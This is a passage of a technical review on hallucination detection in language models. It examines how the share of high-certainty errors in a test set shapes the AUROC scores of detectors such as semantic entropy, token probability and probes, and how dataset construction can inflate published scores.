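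Tan and colleagues found that as models grow, the number of unanimous errors stays about level or rises slightly, while other errors become much rarer. Marking errors could account for some of this pattern in stronger models. If 2% of reference answers are faulty, a model that improves from 50% to 75% on 1,000 questions halves its real errors from 500 to 250, but the number of its correct answers marked wrong rises from 10 to 15. Most of these false errors would look certain. Tan and colleagues checked their marks by hand, but this would not reveal faulty references if the checkers relied on them too.

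Their comparison between models suggests that the effect is limited, at least for smaller models. If Qwen2.5 7B repeats a right answer that is marked wrong because of a faulty reference, Llama 3.1 70B will probably know it and repeat it too, and the two will seem to share a unanimous error. Llama shared 5% of Qwen's unanimous errors on TriviaQA and 16% on SciQ, so right answers that both models repeated can make up at most those shares. Right answers that Llama phrased in varying ways could add a little more. Tan and colleagues published no such comparison for the errors of the 70B and 72B models, where right answers marked wrong should make up a larger part of the total.

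## How the mix of errors determines a detector's score

Most detectors catch high-certainty hallucinations less often than other errors. A published detector score averages over both kinds, so it depends on how many high-certainty errors the test contains as well as on how good the detector is.

### How AUROC works

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. To calculate it, pair every wrong answer with every right answer. A pair counts 1 if the wrong answer has the higher score, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs:

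AUROC = Pr(S_wrong > S_right) + ½ Pr(S_wrong = S_right)

Suppose three right answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.2 and 0.9. The wrong answer at 0.2 scores higher than one right answer, the same as one and lower than one, which counts as 1.5 out of 3. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three, which counts as 3 out of 3. The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUROC is 0.75.

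Researchers like AUROC partly because it doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. If every right answer in the example appeared twice, the AUROC would still be 0.75. But it does depend on which wrong answers are in the test. With three wrong answers at 0.2 instead of one, the total would be 7.5 out of 12 and the AUROC would fall to 0.625, although the detector is the same.

### Splitting the score between two groups of errors

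Suppose a share w of the errors are high-certainty. A randomly chosen wrong answer then has a chance w of being high-certainty and a chance 1 − w of being one of the others. The chance that it beats a random right answer is the average of the chances for the two groups, weighted in the same way:

overall AUROC = w × AUROC on high-certainty errors + (1 − w) × AUROC on other errors

Darshan and colleagues derive the same formula, with ties included. It is exact for any detector and any division of the errors into two groups, provided that both groups are compared with the same correct answers.

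Tan and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on unanimous errors and 0.88 on other errors. If 20% of the errors in a test are unanimous, the overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.80. It drops to 0.67 if half of them are unanimous and to 0.59 if 70% are, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

These three results are approximations because Tan and colleagues built a separate test set, with its own right answers, for each group of errors. If they drew the right answers at random from the same pool, the approximations should be close.

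Darshan and colleagues used the same right answers throughout, so their results for LLaDA allow an exact check. Their detector measures how much three sampled answers disagree, and their high-certainty errors are the majority errors, where at least two of the three answers match.

| Question set | Majority errors, as a share of errors | AUROC on majority errors | AUROC on other errors | Weighted average | Reported overall AUROC |
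|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| HotpotQA | 69.9% | 0.479 | 0.900 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| PopQA | 65.1% | 0.521 | 0.917 | 0.659 | 0.659 |

On TriviaQA, the detector is nearly perfect on 23% of the errors and useless on the rest, which gives it a mediocre overall score of 0.61.

The mix can also reverse which model a detector appears to work better on. On TriviaQA, the same detector scores 0.511 on Dream's majority errors, about the same as on LLaDA's, and 0.881 on Dream's other errors, clearly worse than on LLaDA's. Yet its overall AUROC works out at 0.77 for Dream and 0.61 for LLaDA, because only 30% of Dream's errors are majority errors. If LLaDA had the same mix as Dream, the detector's overall AUROC on LLaDA would be 0.82. Dream's figures come from only 200 questions, but the difference between the two mixes is too large for the small sample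 to explain.

### Token probability, P(True), semantic entropy and probes

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Three of the detectors, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy, need no training. The researchers also tested probes, which are small neural networks trained on labelled examples to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of an answer, whether the answer is wrong. They trained some probes on the question set used for testing and others on a different set, to see whether what a probe learns carries over from one set to another.

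They also tried adding a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A second probe predicts from this model's internal state whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores, using the weight that worked best on a separate set of examples. The second model reads each answer once, whereas earlier methods that compared samples from two models needed 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

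The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four models and two question sets (SciQ and TriviaQA). The last two come from applying the formula to those averages.

| Detector | AUROC on unanimous errors | AUROC on other errors | Overall, if 20% of errors are unanimous | Overall, if 70% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
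| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Every detector scores lower on unanimous errors, but the drop ranges from 0.07 to 0.42. As a result, which detector is best among those that need no training depends on the mix of errors. Semantic entropy beats P(True) only when fewer than about 32% of the errors are unanimous, and above about 56% it also loses to plain token probability. Two research teams could therefore test the same detectors on the same model and recommend different ones, just because their questions produce different mixes of errors.

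Semantic entropy does so badly on unanimous errors because it is almost always zero for them, and an error with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer. If every unanimous error scored zero, the AUROC would be half the share of right answers that scored zero, so it could not exceed 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, an AUROC of 0.46 would then mean that about 92% of the right answers had zero entropy. The AUROC was slightly above 0.5 in two of the eight combinations of model and question set, so a few unanimous errors must have scored above zero. That could happen because the detector used ten samples, while the test for unanimity used fifteen.

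Token probability does little better. A model repeats an answer because it gives that answer a high probability, so unanimous errors tend to have high token probabilities too. P(True) scores range from 0.53 for Qwen2.5 14B on SciQ to 0.75 for the Mistral model on TriviaQA.

The probe scores are probably somewhat higher than a detector would get in practice. Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the two groups of errors, but a real detector doesn't know which group an error belongs to. A single probe trained on both would probably do worse on each, so the probe scores in the last two columns of the table are best read as upper estimates.

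### What a second model adds

The second model helped most where the first model's probe was weakest. When the probe was trained on the other question set, the second model raised the average AUROC by 0.08 on unanimous errors and by 0.04 on other errors. This is consistent with the counts of shared errors, which suggest that models mostly make different unanimous errors.

Tan and colleagues tested four second models for detecting the unanimous errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. The 7B model's own probe scored 0.825 alone, 0.845 with Llama 3.2 3B added, and 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B added. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination gave no weight to the 7B model's internal state and scored 0.869. The best second model therefore seems to be a larger one, preferably from another developer.

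Probes that used only the internal state of a 3B model scored about 0.81, almost as high as the probe on the 7B model that had written the answers. A 3B model is unlikely to know many facts that the 7B model gets wrong, so the probes may partly be detecting how difficult the question is.

### Detectors for answers that never vary

Ma and colleagues designed Semantic Energy for the case in which semantic entropy fails completely, when every sampled answer has the same meaning. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. If two tokens have logits of 20 and 15, the first gets a probability of 99.3%, the same as if the logits were 10 and 5. Earlier research had found that logits tend to be larger for inputs that resemble the training data, so their absolute size might contain information that the probabilities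 lack.

The Semantic Energy of a group of sampled answers that share a meaning is the sum of each answer's average negative token logit, divided by the total number of samples drawn for the question. A lower value means more certainty. Ma and colleagues tested it on questions where all the samples agreed, so the test compares unanimous errors with unanimous right answers. Semantic entropy scores exactly 0.5 on these questions.

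| Model | Question set | Semantic Energy, all samples agree | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.696 | 0.748 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.589 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.658 | 0.751 | 0.810 |

An AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 is better than chance but wouldn't protect users much. With a cut-off that lets through 95% of the unanimous right answers, Semantic Energy would stop only 12% to 20% of the unanimous errors. Ma and colleagues also warn that the usual training method doesn't directly control the overall size of the logits. That size behaves like a measure of familiarity only because of how developers initialise and regularise the model, so Semantic Energy might work less well on a model trained differently.

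Another approach is to change the question and see how the answer changes. Tong and colleagues have the model choose between two candidate answers. In one example, it has to name a musician who was with Warner Bros. Records but not associated with the act All-Stars. It chooses Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, perhaps because it links Clapton more strongly with the record label. Their detector removes the keyword that most affects the choice and asks again. If the model was wrong, it often switches to the right answer, while a model that was right more often becomes undecided.

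The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists when the models seemed to know the relevant facts. That is high for errors of this kind, but the method needs two candidate answers to compare and targets errors caused by a misleading word. Tong and colleagues expect uncertainty measures to work better for unstable reasoning, and checking against outside sources to work better when the model has learned something false.

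### Answers that already express doubt

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports how seven uncertainty-based detectors performed on the errors in its rewording experiment. A miss is an incorrect response that a detector doesn't flag.

| Type of incorrect response | Mean detector score, answer-only instructions | Missed | Mean detector score, "I don't know" also allowed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
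| Never right, no doubt voiced | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Right after some rewording | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Never right, doubt voiced at least once | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model had openly expressed doubt. Users need a warning least for these responses, because the doubt is often visible in the reply.

The other differences are less certain. The miss rates varied so much between the seven detectors (standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points) that a gap of a few points means little. The most striking figure, 50%, comes from a group that made up only about 4% of the incorrect responses in the main labelling.

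If a test counts openly doubtful replies as errors, they form a third group in the weighted average. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.55 on high-certainty errors, 0.80 on other errors and 0.95 on openly doubtful replies. With 40% high-certainty errors and 60% others, its overall AUROC is 0.70. If openly doubtful replies are added until they make up one third of all errors, the AUROC rises to 0.78, with no benefit to users.

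Semantic entropy can have the opposite problem. Repeated refusals have zero entropy, so counting them as errors would lower the method's score. Tan and colleagues avoided both effects by dropping refusals.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* also groups the detectors by the signal they use. Detectors that look for doubt in the wording did worst on the errors that no rewording corrected, and detectors that use internal states did best, which agrees with the results for probes. But the comparison covers only two detectors based on wording and four based on internal states, and one detector is in both groups.

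### Whether the result is true by definition

For semantic entropy, these findings are circular. If researchers define an error as unanimous because all the samples agree, a detector that looks for disagreement has to miss it, so the limit of about 0.5 follows from the definition. Darshan and colleagues raise the same point about their own results. The agreement that defines a majority error correlated at −0.94 to −1.00 with the disagreement their detector measures, and they treat the resulting gap as a description rather than as evidence.

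The objection leaves open whether recurring errors are harder to detect in general, or only for detectors that rely on recurrence. The weighted average still holds, however the groups are defined, and the errors can still do harm because a user of an agreement-based detector will miss them.

Darshan and colleagues kept the same two groups of errors and changed the detector. Two of the new detectors compare the three full responses with each other, one by shared words and the other by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. A third uses only one response and works only for diffusion models. It tracks when the model settled on each word of the answer and how confident it was both before and when it did. The table gives the range across models and question sets.

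| Detector | AUROC on majority errors | AUROC on other errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among short answers | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Shared words in full responses | 0.46 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Similarity of meaning in full responses | 0.53 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.89 | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Confidence while writing one response | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

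The gap shrinks with each change but never disappears. However, the two comparisons of full responses only partly address the objection, because they still measure how much the samples vary. If a model names the same wrong person three times, its three responses will usually share more words too.

Darshan and colleagues also used one set of samples to sort the errors and another to score them. For each of the 50 questions per dataset, they randomly split LLaDA's 18 responses in half, and they repeated the split 50 times. The gap for shared words was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA, and the gap for similarity of meaning on PopQA was 0.02. This rules out chance agreement in one set of samples as the source of the gap. But a model that tends to repeat an answer will do so in both halves, so the test doesn't separate recurrence from difficulty.

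The detector that uses a single response is the strictest test, because it has no information about whether the answer recurs. For LLaDA, the gap was 0.09 to 0.12, about a quarter of the original, and is unlikely to be due to chance on any of the three question sets. For Dream, the gap was statistically significant only on PopQA. This is fairly good evidence that recurring errors are somewhat harder to detect even when the detector doesn't use recurrence, but only for one or two diffusion models.

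Darshan and colleagues raised the AUROC on LLaDA's majority errors to between 0.69 and 0.88 by combining signals from several responses with signals from the writing process and the question. On TriviaQA, with a cut-off that flagged at most 30% of right answers, this detector caught 58% of the majority errors and 92% of the other errors.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* faces a similar objection, because it defines its most stubborn errors as those that no rewording of the question corrects. The researchers reply that the methods they tested were given only the original question, not the rewordings or labels, and that the stubborn errors were also harder to correct with methods that don't use rewording.

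### Sorting errors by what happens inside the model

Another reply is to sort errors without using agreement. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked information about the subject, here Obama, from reaching the point where the model writes its answer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if its change was larger than the average change for right answers. "Chicago" would be an example, because the model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. The other errors were mostly guesses about subjects the model knew little about.

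For Llama, 16% of the errors were associated hallucinations. The table shows how well three detectors did on the two groups.

| Detector | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, other errors | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the last token's internal state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

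The pattern is close to what Tan and colleagues found for unanimous errors, even though the errors here were not sorted by sampling the model repeatedly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned and give little information about whether its output is true.

However, their sorting method is not entirely independent of certainty. Blocking the subject probably leaves the model guessing among many possible answers, so its probabilities will change a lot if it had given one answer a high probability, and little if it was already guessing. The method may therefore select confident errors, which would partly explain the low score for token probability. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found that the probabilities were more concentrated for associated hallucinations than for other errors. The low scores for the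 probes are harder to explain this way.

They also report that detection got worse when they mixed the two groups, with AUROC falling from about 0.9 on the other errors alone to about 0.8. They attribute this to the associated hallucinations in the training data. But weighting AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.93 equally gives 0.81, so the mix of errors in the test set alone could account for most of the drop.

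The mix in this experiment depended strongly on how well known the subjects were, which Cheang and colleagues measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. For Llama, associated hallucinations were about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% of those on the most popular. If token probability worked equally well on each group of errors at every level of popularity, its overall AUROC would be 0.86 for the least popular subjects and 0.75 for the most popular. A test on obscure people would therefore overstate how well this detector works for users who mostly ask about famous ones.

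## Whether detection datasets contain enough high-certainty errors

A detector's overall score is a weighted average over high-certainty errors and other errors, so published scores will be too high if test sets contain fewer high-certainty errors than users encounter. The share of high-certainty errors in a test set depends on where the wrong answers come from, whether researchers count refusals as wrong, and which questions and models they choose.

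### Where the wrong answers come from

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts test sets by how the errors got into them. In a natural set, a model answers questions normally and researchers then mark its answers. Examples include studies that ask a model trivia questions and the GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT experiment, in which people rated each sentence as accurate or as having a minor or major inaccuracy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to 17 datasets that include trivia, summaries, mathematics and computer code.

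A semi-natural set also contains a model's real errors, but they are collected under conditions chosen to make errors more likely. PsiloQA withheld information that the model needed to answer, and HaluEval-Wild picked real users' questions that were likely to make models fail. A synthetic set contains errors produced on purpose. HaluEval, one of the most widely used sets, had ChatGPT write plausible wrong answers.

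Belikova and Rykov argue that the way researchers build a dataset determines which errors it contains. In their view, semi-natural datasets contain too many of the kinds of errors their builders provoked, and a detector that scores well on synthetic errors may not do as well on errors that models make in use. The argument is sound, but it rests on descriptions of the datasets. Their one experiment is about a different problem, how scoring rules treat annotators who agree on an error but mark different lengths of text.

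### Errors the tested model would not make

Suppose a model asked for the largest planet gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.97 and "Saturn" 0.02. A synthetic dataset might use "Saturn" as the wrong answer. Researchers feed that answer to the model, which is called teacher forcing, and record the answer's token probability or the model's internal state. The model gives "Saturn" a low probability, so a detector based on token probability flags it easily. But the model would almost never have written "Saturn" itself, so this error isn't one of its high-certainty hallucinations.

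Detectors that score the question instead of the answer have the opposite problem. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's samples, so it is the same for "Jupiter" and "Saturn". It therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a set with one right and one wrong answer to every question. Synthetic pairs can overstate how well one kind of detector works and make another look no better than chance.

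Natural sets have a milder version of this problem when researchers reuse one model's errors to test detectors on another. On TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues found that other models shared at most 14% of Qwen2.5 7B's unanimous errors. If 20% of the first model's errors are unanimous and the second model shares 14% of those, about 3% of the set's errors are unanimous for both. The second model's true share would be somewhat higher, because it may be certain of some answers on which the first model varied.

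Synthetic sets can also give detectors clues unrelated to certainty. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on up to 12 models and six test sets. In four of the sets, the prompt contained both a right and a wrong answer. To see how much the wording alone revealed, they used the word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference answer as a detector, giving more weight to rare words.

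| Test set | Source of the labels | Both answers in the prompt | AUROC of the word comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Pairs written by ChatGPT | Yes | 0.98 |
| Legal | Experts' correctness scores | Yes | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | Pairs of right and wrong answers | Yes | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Pairs of right and wrong answers | Yes | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth | Expert annotation | No | about 0.50 |
| HaluBench | Automated judge | No | about 0.50 |

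On the first four sets, detectors that could exploit the wording had AUROCs of 0.85 to 1.00, but their scores fell to near chance without that clue. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that building tests this way raised AUROC by up to 0.43.

The word comparison needs the reference answer, which a detector in real use would not have. The comparison's score of 0.98 shows that right and wrong answers in HaluEval differ greatly in wording, but it doesn't prove that the other detectors relied on that difference. The wording clue also depends partly on how researchers use a dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu put TruthfulQA's ready-made answers in the prompt, while Li and colleagues had models write their own answers to the same questions, so two scores on TruthfulQA may measure different things.

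Most scores were low on the two datasets without answers in the prompt. All 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, but detectors that need no labels scored near chance. These results don't show how well the detectors would work on a model's own errors either, because the labels came with the datasets. All the models therefore presumably read the same stored answers, which other models had written.

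### Refusals and hedged answers

If researchers count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the share of errors that are high-certainty falls. For example, if 30 of a dataset's 100 errors are high-certainty, adding 50 refusals lowers the share from 30% to 20%.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* audited 91 papers to find out how researchers treat uncertainty. The papers came from five conferences on machine learning and language processing, held between 2021 and 2025. All of them dealt with text and had "hallucination" in the title. The table shows how the papers defined the term.

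| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| Text that departs from a given source | 19 | 21% |
| Text that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

The audit also found that 23% of the papers treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. This figure leaves out papers with either of the last two definitions. Across all 91 papers, 25 (27%) make the distinction, including some that mention it without applying it in their experiments. Lists in the audit's appendix show that only 15 of the 91 (16%) both define hallucination as a confident or plausible error and distinguish detecting it from estimating uncertainty.

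The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work. When asked what matters most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, which was the most common answer. They replied before learning what the researchers expected to find, which makes the result more credible. But the sample is small, and authors who care about the distinction may have been more likely to reply.

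The audit is good evidence that few papers separate these categories, but weaker evidence that their test sets contain too few high-certainty errors, because researchers can treat all wrong answers alike and still remove refusals before testing. Tan and colleagues removed them, as did Li and colleagues, whose grading software labels each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention.

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors that measure the geometry of a model's internal state, using data that counted hedged answers as hallucinations even when they were correct. They wrote correct answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and how often a word appears in a list. They changed the number in some answers to make them wrong, and added a word like "probably" or "maybe"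 to others while leaving the number correct. They then fed the answers to Llama 3.1 8B and scored them with the detectors.

With the three subjects mixed, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69 on the hedged but correct answers and 0.56 to 0.60 on the most severe factual errors. Within single subjects, the hedged answers were easier to detect in eight of the nine comparisons. In multiplication, for example, all three detectors scored 0.99 on the hedged answers and between 0.86 and 0.92 on the wrong ones. Including hedged answers in a test set can therefore make a detector look better at finding errors than it is. The size of this effect in ordinary test sets is unknown, because the hedged answers here followed a fixed template and the detectors may have reacted only to the extra word.

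The detectors also did better on more severe errors, where the wrong product was further from the right one. One detector's score rose from 0.71 on the mildest errors to 0.86 on the most severe. People who invent wrong answers for a test set can therefore make it easy without meaning to.

### Which questions and models researchers keep

Many test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, including HaluEval, MedHallu and HaluBench as used in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison. Balancing does no harm by itself. If a model makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and researchers keep all the errors and a random 300 of the right answers, the proportion of errors that are high-certainty stays the same, and so, on average, does the AUROC.

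Pairing right and wrong answers removes more of the high-certainty errors. If researchers wanted one right and one wrong answer to each question, both written by the tested model, they would have to keep only the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This would exclude every error the model makes each time it answers, because it never gives a right answer to pair with the wrong one.

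Other filters raise the share of high-certainty errors. Tong and colleagues report some results only for questions where a separate check suggested that the model knew the facts. They expect a model that lacks a fact to spread its probability over several answers, so this filter probably removes many uncertain errors. The filter suits their study of models that know the facts but pick the wrong answer, but it makes a detector's score on the remaining questions a poor guide to its performance on all questions.

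The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of questions. Tan and colleagues found that 11% of Llama 3.2 3B's errors were unanimous, compared with 32% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Small models are popular for testing detectors because they need little compute. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on two small models, with 200 TriviaQA questions each. On Llama 3.2 3B, a simple count of the words shared across samples had an AUROC of 0.836, ahead of SelfCheckGPT (0.723), a token-probability measure (0.718) and semantic entropy (0.691).

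These scores are imprecise because the models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly. The margins of error were so wide that the simple method was statistically tied with the others on both models. Accuracy of 6% is also suspiciously low for Llama 3.2 3B, since Yeom and colleagues measured about 15% even for the smaller 1B version on a mix of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The difference may come from compressing the models to run on a phone or laptop, or from strict grading.

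Ganesh and colleagues found on TruthfulQA that questions about common misconceptions raise the share of high-certainty errors. Detectors that rely on uncertainty should then do worse on TruthfulQA than on ordinary questions, but in one comparison Cherif's did better, with an average AUROC of 0.600 on TruthfulQA and 0.545 on Natural Questions. The small models he tested hallucinated on 93% of TruthfulQA questions, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

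This is only weak evidence against the effect of the mix. Models this small may not have learned the myths well enough to repeat them every time, and they gave only about 14 right answers to TruthfulQA questions in total. But the result shows that a detector's score depends on more than the benchmark's share of misconceptions.

Faulty reference answers also raise the apparent share of high-certainty errors, because correct answers get marked wrong. These false errors lower the scores of uncertainty-based detectors rather than inflating them.

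### What real conversations contain

To tell whether test sets contain too few high-certainty errors, researchers need to know how common these errors are in actual use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) is the closest attempt so far to measure this. It uses 400 conversations from a public collection of a million chats between people and 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two answers, and three trained annotators marked the answers by hand.

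Hallucinations appeared in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). Of these, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 did not match what the user had asked, and nine contradicted the answer itself or the conversation. Factual errors, the kind that most detection studies test, therefore appeared in about 20% of answers. The rate was highest, at 60%, for questions about mathematics and questions about dates and times.

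Ren and colleagues did not measure how certain the models were, so their study does not show what share of the errors were high-certainty. They removed chats in which personal names had been blacked out, which probably removed many questions about little-known people, about whom models tend to invent details. They also left out stories and computer code, and kept the most typical questions from each group of similar ones. Models are more likely to guess on unusual questions, so the remaining errors may be more certain than those in the full collection of conversations.

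The annotators agreed only moderately on which answers contained hallucinations (a kappa of 0.59), and one annotator marked half of the conversations alone, so some of the 251 hallucinations are doubtful. The models date from 2023, and newer ones probably make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them.

Researchers could still use this collection to get a first estimate of how many errors in real conversations are unanimous. They could ask each of the 25 models that is still available the same questions, 15 times each, and compare the result with the 5% to 32% that Tan and colleagues found on trivia.

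### Whether published scores are inflated

The evidence shows that a detector's score depends on the mix of errors and that researchers rarely report the mix. None of the three broad reviews of test sets classifies errors by certainty, so a reader can't tell from them what share of a set's errors are high-certainty. Belikova and Rykov sort sets by the source of the errors, the categories of error and the length of text that annotators mark. Li and colleagues group them by task, such as summarising or writing code, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu group them by whether the answers appear in the prompt.

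The claim that test sets contain fewer high-certainty errors than users encounter is an inference. It is reasonable for synthetic sets, because a model is unlikely to be certain of an error that someone else invented for it. It is also reasonable when a detector is tested on small models but will later run on a large one.

In Tan and colleagues' results, semantic entropy's AUROC was on average 0.42 lower on unanimous errors than on other errors, so a test set whose unanimous share is 10 percentage points too low would overstate its score by about 0.04. The overstatement would be about 0.02 for token probability and 0.01 for P(True). Suppose a team tests semantic entropy on a 3B model, where 11% of errors are unanimous, and then uses it with a 70B model, where 32% are. If the detector works equally well on each group of errors in both models, the test overstates the detector's score on the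 70B model by about 0.09. For P(True), the overstatement would be less than 0.03.

The mix of errors is therefore a serious problem for semantic entropy and similar methods, but a small one for detectors that do nearly as well on unanimous errors. The wording clues that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe could have a much larger effect, which they estimate at up to 0.43. These clues are often the better explanation for a very high score on a synthetic dataset.

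Differences in the mix of high- and low-certainty errors could also explain why detector rankings change between settings. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on four models, with extra tests on models of about 70 billion parameters. They found that a detector's success depended on both the task and the model, and that results for stated confidence varied especially widely. Detectors with access to a model's internal states reached the highest scores but were not reliably better. Differences in answer length, task type and model training would also produce such changes, and nobody can tell how much each factor contributes without a count of high-certainty errors for each setting.

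Several findings count against a general claim of inflation. Natural datasets contain many stable errors, including the unanimous errors on TriviaQA and the persistent ones on TruthfulQA. Users may encounter fewer high-certainty errors than these datasets contain, particularly if they ask about obscure subjects, where Cheang and colleagues found few errors based on strong learned associations. A test set could therefore contain too many high-certainty errors for one group of users and too few for another.

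Detectors trained on synthetic errors can also work on real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that a model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 genuine errors. The best detector found all 20 but also raised a false alarm on 22.1% of the other cases. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector flagged about 250 correct ones, and only about one flag in 14 pointed to a real error. With only 20 errors in the test, a detector that misses 15% of such errors would still have about a 4% chance of catching them all.

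The result shows that synthetic training data can be useful, but it has little bearing on high-certainty errors. *HalluPeer* did not record how certain the writers of the reviews were, and a detector that checks a review against the paper can work without this information.
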